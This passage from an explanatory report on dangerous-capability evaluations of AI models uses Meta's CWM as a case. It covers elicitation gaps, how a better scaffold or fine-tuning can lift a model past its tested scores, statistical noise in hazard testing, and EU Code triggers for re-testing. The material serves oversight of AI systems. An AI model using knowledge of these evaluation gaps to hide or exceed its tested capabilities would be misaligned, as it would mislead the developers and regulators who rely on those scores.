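2. The test tasks require the same capability and are no harder than the real thing.
3. The testers got at least as much out of the model as any relevant attacker could.
4. The model failed the tasks.
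5. Attackers would therefore fail to cause the harm with it.

A score establishes only that the model failed. The developer needs other evidence for the first three steps.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly disputes the third. They argue that tests can't establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of memory flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. When a later project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They add that a model that narrowly fails a task might learn the missing skill from material in its prompt.

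They are more hopeful about assessing misuse than about assessing systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to do better than the attackers. That is possible in principle if the evaluators have something the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Publishing the parameters removes that advantage. With CWM, attackers are better placed than Meta's testers were, because they can fine-tune the model and the testers didn't.

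An autonomous system is harder to assess because it might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

Barnett and Thiergart also question whether warning signs will appear in time. Developers often test for an easier "precursor" skill, and if the model lacks it, they assume they can safely continue training for a while. This works only if the easier skill appears well before the dangerous one and a test falls between the two. If the same advance produces both skills, developers get no warning. The short interval between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview suggests that warnings can be brief even when they come.

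Later work partly answers this criticism. OpenAI, for example, tried to satisfy the third step with its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar tasks a model must fail before it very probably can't do others of the same type. They don't give a number but recommend varying the tasks and letting them overlap, so that one lucky or unlucky result matters less.

The EU Code's safety margin is another partial answer. Among other things, the margin should account for how accurate similar assessments have been, which a developer can estimate from its own record. If outsiders have typically doubled the developer's scores within a year of release, the developer should treat a score of 30% as 60%.

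Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test proves an upper bound, but developers can make useful decisions without proof. They need the model's test performance to fall short of what the harm requires by more than attackers could plausibly improve it.

CWM's gap in hacking looks wide, since it completed less than half the steps on practice machines even after the team had given it the route. The jump from 5% to 100% shows that wide gaps can close, though that was on a single class of flaws.

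CWM matched the experts on several of the written biology tests, so an argument that the model lacks dangerous biology capabilities would have to rest on the difficulty of laboratory work, which Meta didn't test. That leaves the comparison with other open models as Meta's main argument on biology.

### Whether broader tests add too much noise

With a fixed budget, testing for more hazards makes each result less precise, because each hazard gets fewer tasks. If an evaluator can run 400 tasks and the model succeeds at 20% of them, a test of one hazard has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the evaluator splits the tasks evenly among ten hazards, the margin for each is about 12 points. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

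The objection is correct about the noise, but it leaves out the error from not testing. A coding-only evaluation of CWM would have produced no virology result. An evaluator who then assumed that a coding model could answer none of the questions would have been wrong by about 24 points, while Song and colleagues' estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Statisticians call this kind of scatter variance, and they call a consistent error in one direction bias. Concentrating tests on one hazard reduces the variance for that hazard, but it does not reduce the bias in the evaluator's assumptions about the others.

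The objection does count against testing many hazards badly. Gekker and colleagues warn that one excellent evaluation seldom supports a meaningful conclusion, and that many poor ones are usually no better. Starting with a short test of each hazard keeps the cost down, and retesting with new tasks whenever a result suggests danger will remove most false alarms.

Adding questions also helps more than repeating the same ones. The team asked CWM each of 100 questions about human pathogens seven times, and the margin of error was still 7.8 points. On WMDP-Bio, asking 1,273 questions once each gave a margin of 2.3 points. Repetition reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, and most of the uncertainty in the pathogen results probably came from having so few questions.

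### When results expire

A conclusion about a model holds for particular tools, users and amounts of computing power, and part of the evidence may go out of date when one of these changes.

| Change | Example for CWM | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | Someone publishes a hacking agent that suits it | Repeat the hacking tests |
| Further training | Someone fine-tunes it on virology protocols | Repeat the biology tests on the new version |
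| Wider access | A website offers it to people who couldn't run it themselves | Measure how much it helps novices |
| More computing | Attackers can afford much longer runs | Raise the 15-minute limit |
| Old test material | Cybench solutions spread through training data | Replace the tasks |
| New facts about a comparison model | gpt-oss-120b proves more dangerous than expected | Reconsider the comparison |

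Developers who sign the EU Code must plan for such changes by setting trigger points for lighter tests in advance and justifying their choice. The European Commission's chapter suggests defining the triggers by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used at run time, or what the model's surroundings allow it to do. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer widens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one.

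A trigger based only on training compute would miss a fine-tuning run on a few thousand virology examples, and an automated test that uses last year's scaffold could miss an improvement from a new one.

Before putting a model on the market, developers must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for calling the risks acceptable. For CWM, such a condition might be that someone publishes a fine-tuned version that beats every other open model at hacking. A condition this specific is useful because outsiders can check whether it has occurred.

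CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code also requires developers to define their risk levels in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Commission's powers to enforce the Act began on August 2, 2026, though developers may comply with it without following the Code.

Re-testing is least useful for open models such as CWM, because Meta can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the effect of later tools and training before the parameters are public, so the lack of fine-tuning tests is a bigger weakness than it would be for a closed model.

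### Questions to ask of any report

- When did the evaluators run the tests, and on which version of the model?
- Does the conclusion cover any hazard that they didn't test?
- Is the claim about what the model can do, or only about how it compares with other models? If it is a comparison, has anyone shown that those models are acceptably safe?
- Could a realistic attacker do something with the model that the testers didn't try, such as fine-tuning it?
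- How many tasks are behind each zero, and how did the evaluators choose them?
- When the model failed, how close did it come?
- What would make the results out of date, and who is watching for it?
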